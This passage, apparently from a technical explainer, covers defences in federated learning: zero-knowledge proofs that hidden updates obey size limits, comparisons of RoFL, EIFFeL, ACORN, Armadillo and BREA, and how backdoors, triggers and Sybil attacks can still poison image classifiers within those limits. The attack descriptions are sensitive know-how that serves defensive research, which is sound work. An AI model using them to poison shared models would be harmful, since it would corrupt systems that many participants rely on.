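With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the total, −46. One participant may have sent −50, or all five may have sent −9.2. No calculation on the total can distinguish these cases, so the server cannot apply any of the three rules on its own.

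### Proving that a hidden update is small

Most researchers filter hidden updates using a rule that each participant can satisfy alone. Each participant commits to its update and proves in zero knowledge that the update obeys the rule, which is usually a limit on the update's size.

With 100 participants and no limit on the length of an update, an attacker can move the average by 1 by sending an update of length 100. If every update must have a length of at most 1, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.01 per round, and five can move it by at most 0.05. But an attacker who pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds could still move the model by 1 in total.

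The limit may apply to each number in the update or to the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A proof of the length limit has to account for arithmetic that wraps around. In a field with 101 elements, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0. A proof based only on this sum would treat the update's length as 0 when it is actually about 10. The participant therefore also has to prove that each number is small enough for the sum not to wrap around.

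*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses sums of squares for such range checks. A whole number x lies between 0 and 7 exactly when n = x(7 − x) is not negative, and in that case 4n + 1 is the sum of three squares. For x = 5, n is 10, and 41 = 6² + 2² + 1². For x = 9, n is −18, and 4n + 1 is −71, which cannot be a sum of squares. The participant commits to the three square roots, and the proof shows that the equation holds. The proof must also rule out wrapping around, but a very loose limit on the numbers is enough for that.

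### RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines masks and commitments by making each masked number itself a commitment. The server multiplies all the commitments to get a commitment to the sum, so a participant can prove a size limit on the same commitments that the server multiplies. RoFL needs a separate commitment for every number, which makes the messages large. For an update with 262,000 numbers, a participant sends 51 to 75 MB, 48 to 72 times as much as without protection, and a fast computer takes about two and a half minutes to produce the proof.

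RoFL can save time by checking only a random sample of the numbers in an update. The server picks the sample after the participant has committed to the numbers. If 0.5% of them are too large, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling reduces the proving time from 154 seconds to 9. But as with sampled layers, it usually misses a single bad value, in this case almost 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes so few numbers would have to be extremely sophisticated, but Bell and colleagues, discussing another system that samples, warn that one or a few very large values can corrupt a model.

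*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the participants check each other. To share the number 5 among five others, a participant can hide it in the line 5 + 2z, where the slope 2 is chosen at random, and hand out the values 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. One value reveals nothing about the number, but any two determine the line. If someone reports 20 instead of 11, the other four values still fall on one line, so the false value can be identified. Participants share their updates and proofs this way, use the shares to check the proofs, and add up only the shares of updates that pass, which gives the server shares of the total.

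EIFFeL works if fewer than a third of the participants are malicious, and it keeps updates private even from a server that breaks the protocol. It can enforce any fixed check on a single update, such as whether the update is close enough to a reference that the server computed on public data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four such checks against seven attacks. On images of digits and clothing, the resulting models were about as accurate as when the server applied the same checks to visible updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, because the updates had to shrink from 273,000 numbers to 10,000 for the protocol to handle them.

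ACORN commits to an entire update in 256 bits, so its proofs add little traffic. The table gives Bell and colleagues' figures for 1,000 participants and 262,144 numbers per update, assuming that up to 5% of participants cheat and another 5% drop out.

| System | Rules | If an update breaks the rule | Data per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | It counts like any other | 0.7 MB |
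| RoFL | Size limits | The round fails | Over 51 MB |
| EIFFeL | Any fixed check on one update | The others leave it out | 240 GB (extrapolated) |
| ACORN-detect | Size limits | The round fails | 1.0 MB |
| ACORN-robust | Size limits | The server leaves it out | 1.4 MB |

EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of participants, so it suits a group of hospitals much better than a million phones.

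ACORN still requires a lot of computation from participants. On four learning tasks with models of 19,000 to 818,000 parameters, participants' computation took 1.8 to 21 times as long when they had to prove that their updates were within a length limit as it did with secure aggregation alone. A laptop takes almost five minutes to process an update of about a million 16-bit numbers. If the time kept growing in proportion to the size of the update, a billion-parameter model would take more than three days per round.

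### Removing a cheater without stopping the round

If 1% of participants are malicious and the server picks 100 at random for each round, about 63% of rounds include at least one attacker. Attackers who only want to stop the training can therefore ruin most rounds in RoFL or ACORN-detect by breaking the rules, at least until the server finds and bans them.

ACORN-robust avoids this by having each pair of participants commit to their shared mask. If the two commitments differ, one of the pair is cheating, and the server can exclude the cheater and remove the leftover masks. Two cheaters could cover for each other, so participants have to commit before they learn who their partners are. Finding all the cheaters takes many exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 for 1,000 participants, and that the server has to wait for slow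 phones in each one.

Armadillo needs only three rounds of communication, however many participants there are. Each participant encrypts its long update with a short key and proves that the encryption is correct and the update is within the limit. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and a small committee of participants helps it recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Armadillo computes a sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, but each participant does about 1.6 times as much computation.

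RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to keep updates private even from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues dispute this, which leaves a guarantee only against a server that follows the protocol. The usual privacy proof shows that a simulator that knows only the sum of the updates could have faked all the messages. The simulator sends random-looking numbers, then adjusts the masks after learning who dropped out so that the total comes out right. But when participants have to prove that they computed their masks correctly, their commitments fix the masks, and the simulator can't adjust them. This leaves a gap in the privacy proof but does not provide an attack on either system.

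More simply, a malicious server can also send one participant a model designed to make the resulting update reveal private data. Bell and colleagues suggest that participants compare hashes of the models they received, which would expose a server that sent different models to different participants.

### Backdoors that stay within the limit

In Armadillo, malicious participants can affect the result only by submitting a different update within the permitted range, so the protection depends on what an attacker can do with such an update.

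Lycklama and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers. In the digit experiment, the server picked 30 of 3,383 participants per round. Without a limit on update length, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30. A limit stopped this attack in both experiments, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

One attacker then took part in every round. With a well-chosen limit, a backdoor meant to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones had a success rate below 10% throughout training. But when the attacker targeted only sevens written in the European style, which are rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. In the other experiment, a backdoor targeting images of a particular airline's planes took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

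The rare targets were easier because hardly any honest participant had examples that would correct the model. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker pushes the model by 0.01 per round in some direction, and honest participants undo a share c of the total displacement d each round:

d_{t+1} = (1 − c) · d_t + 0.01.

If honest participants undo a fraction c of the displacement each round, it levels off at 0.01/c. At 10% per round, it never exceeds 0.1. At 0.1%, it can reach 10, and if nobody has relevant data, it grows indefinitely. Attackers can create rare inputs by adding a trigger. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to ordinary images of sevens, the previously unsuccessful attack succeeded within the same limit.

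Attackers who control more of the participants can also target common inputs. With two attackers among the 30, the backdoor for ordinary sevens still failed, but with eight, it worked more than half the time. A limit applies to each participant separately, so an attacker who can register many fake participants gains influence with each one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) focuses on these attacks, known as *Sybil attacks*.

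Size limits still make an attack much harder in practice. If a server picks 100 phones per round from a pool of 100,000, an attacker needs to control about 1,000 phones in the pool to average one per round. Without a limit, a single phone that the server picks once may be enough. Bell and colleagues also cite a study by Shejwalkar and others which concluded that, in production systems, size limits are sufficient protection against attackers who just want to make the model useless.

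### Honest participants who look like attackers

Suppose five of 100 participants are hospitals that treat a rare disease. They all push one weight up by 1, while the other 95 have no reason to change it. Averaging the updates raises the weight by 0.05, as it would if five attackers had sent the same updates. Taking the median instead leaves the weight unchanged, so the model would not learn anything about the disease from this weight. The updates alone don't show whether the five are hospitals with unusual patients or attackers.

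Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a limit on the size of updates cannot stop attacks on rare inputs without also preventing the model from learning unusual data. Proofs of training would not solve this, because an attacker can run the training procedure correctly on mislabelled images. In the experiments, this kind of data poisoning also planted backdoors for rare inputs effectively.

The limit also has to fit the training task. In the digit experiment, a limit of 10 let backdoors through, while 0.1 slowed training because honest participants had to shrink their updates. Updates get shorter as training progresses, so a limit that works early may be too high later. Lycklama and colleagues had participants report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the participants lie. This limit stopped the backdoors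 for common inputs without slowing training. But an honest participant whose update is five times as long as the median has to shrink it to 30% of its original length, and participants with unusual data are probably the most likely to have such long updates.

Differentially private training makes it harder for a model to memorise rare examples, including an attacker's. It can also make the model less accurate, and the drop in accuracy may be larger for some groups than others.

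### Comparing updates without revealing them

Participants or servers can also use multiparty computation or encryption to compute a robust rule such as Krum on hidden updates. In *BREA*, which uses a version of Krum, participants hold shares of each other's updates and use them to calculate the distance between every pair of updates. The server then picks out the outliers. The work grows with the cube of the number of participants. For 250 participants and updates of only 1,000 numbers, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found EIFFeL 18.5 times faster than BREA, which puts BREA at more than three minutes per round.

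BREA also reveals the distances between all updates to the server. If one of the server's accomplices submitted the single number 1.0 and an honest participant's number is 0.3 away, that participant must have sent 0.7 or 1.3. A second accomplice who submitted a different number lets the server tell which. The server needs more accomplices to work out longer updates completely, but every distance narrows the possibilities.

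Robust rules are slow to compute on hidden data because they depend on comparisons. As in SecureCROWN, the steps must not depend on the hidden values, so a sorting program has to carry out every step, even the unnecessary ones.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by letting the server see the updates and hiding them only from everyone else. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the sum and leaves out those that differ too much. It then proves in zero knowledge that it applied this filter and added up the remaining updates correctly. The proof doesn't reveal which updates the server rejected or how many, so attackers get less feedback on how far an update can differ before the server rejects it. In tests with several poisoning attacks, the model lost less than four percentage points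 of accuracy on average.

A direction filter also leaves attackers some room. It measures the cosine of the angle between an update and the reference. If it accepts any cosine of at least 0.7, an attacker can send an update of length 1 with a component of 0.7 in the honest direction and √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71, in a perpendicular direction of its choice. The filter therefore stops an attacker from pushing directly against everyone else, but permits a sideways push about 71% as strong as a size limit of 1 alone would allow.

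Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not hide participants' updates from the server because they thought combining privacy with robustness and verification was too much for one paper. They mention schemes that use encryption or trusted hardware to combine privacy with robust filters, but note that these schemes rarely consider a server that manipulates the filtered result.

Splitting each update between two or more servers makes checking it much more efficient, and the update stays hidden as long as the servers do not all work together to reconstruct it. But one dishonest server may still be able to corrupt the result. If an update of 3 is split into the shares 907 and −904, a server that adds 50 to its share raises the total by 50 without knowing the update. Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that when a server is malicious, several well-known schemes of this kind, including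 Prio and Elsa, mainly guarantee privacy, not that the inputs are valid. Companies have also told Lycklama and colleagues that they struggle to set up truly independent servers, even with an outside non-profit running one.

### What the server can do with sums alone

Some defences need only the sum of the updates or the finished model, so they work with ordinary secure aggregation. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite SparseFed, which applies only the largest changes in the combined update and sets the rest to zero. The server can also train several models on different random groups of participants and combine their answers by vote, a method similar to voting among models trained on separate parts of a dataset.

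The server could also divide participants into groups, run secure aggregation in each, and take the median of the groups' sums. With 2,000 participants in 20 groups of 100, nine attackers can affect at most nine groups, so the median stays within the range of the honest groups' sums. But if 1% of participants are malicious and spread at random, only about 37% of the groups will have no attacker, and the median is no longer reliable. Groups of ten would raise that share to about 90%, but the server would then see sums of only ten updates. Bell and colleagues put the minimum for acceptable privacy and accuracy at between 100 and 10,000 participants, depending on the application.
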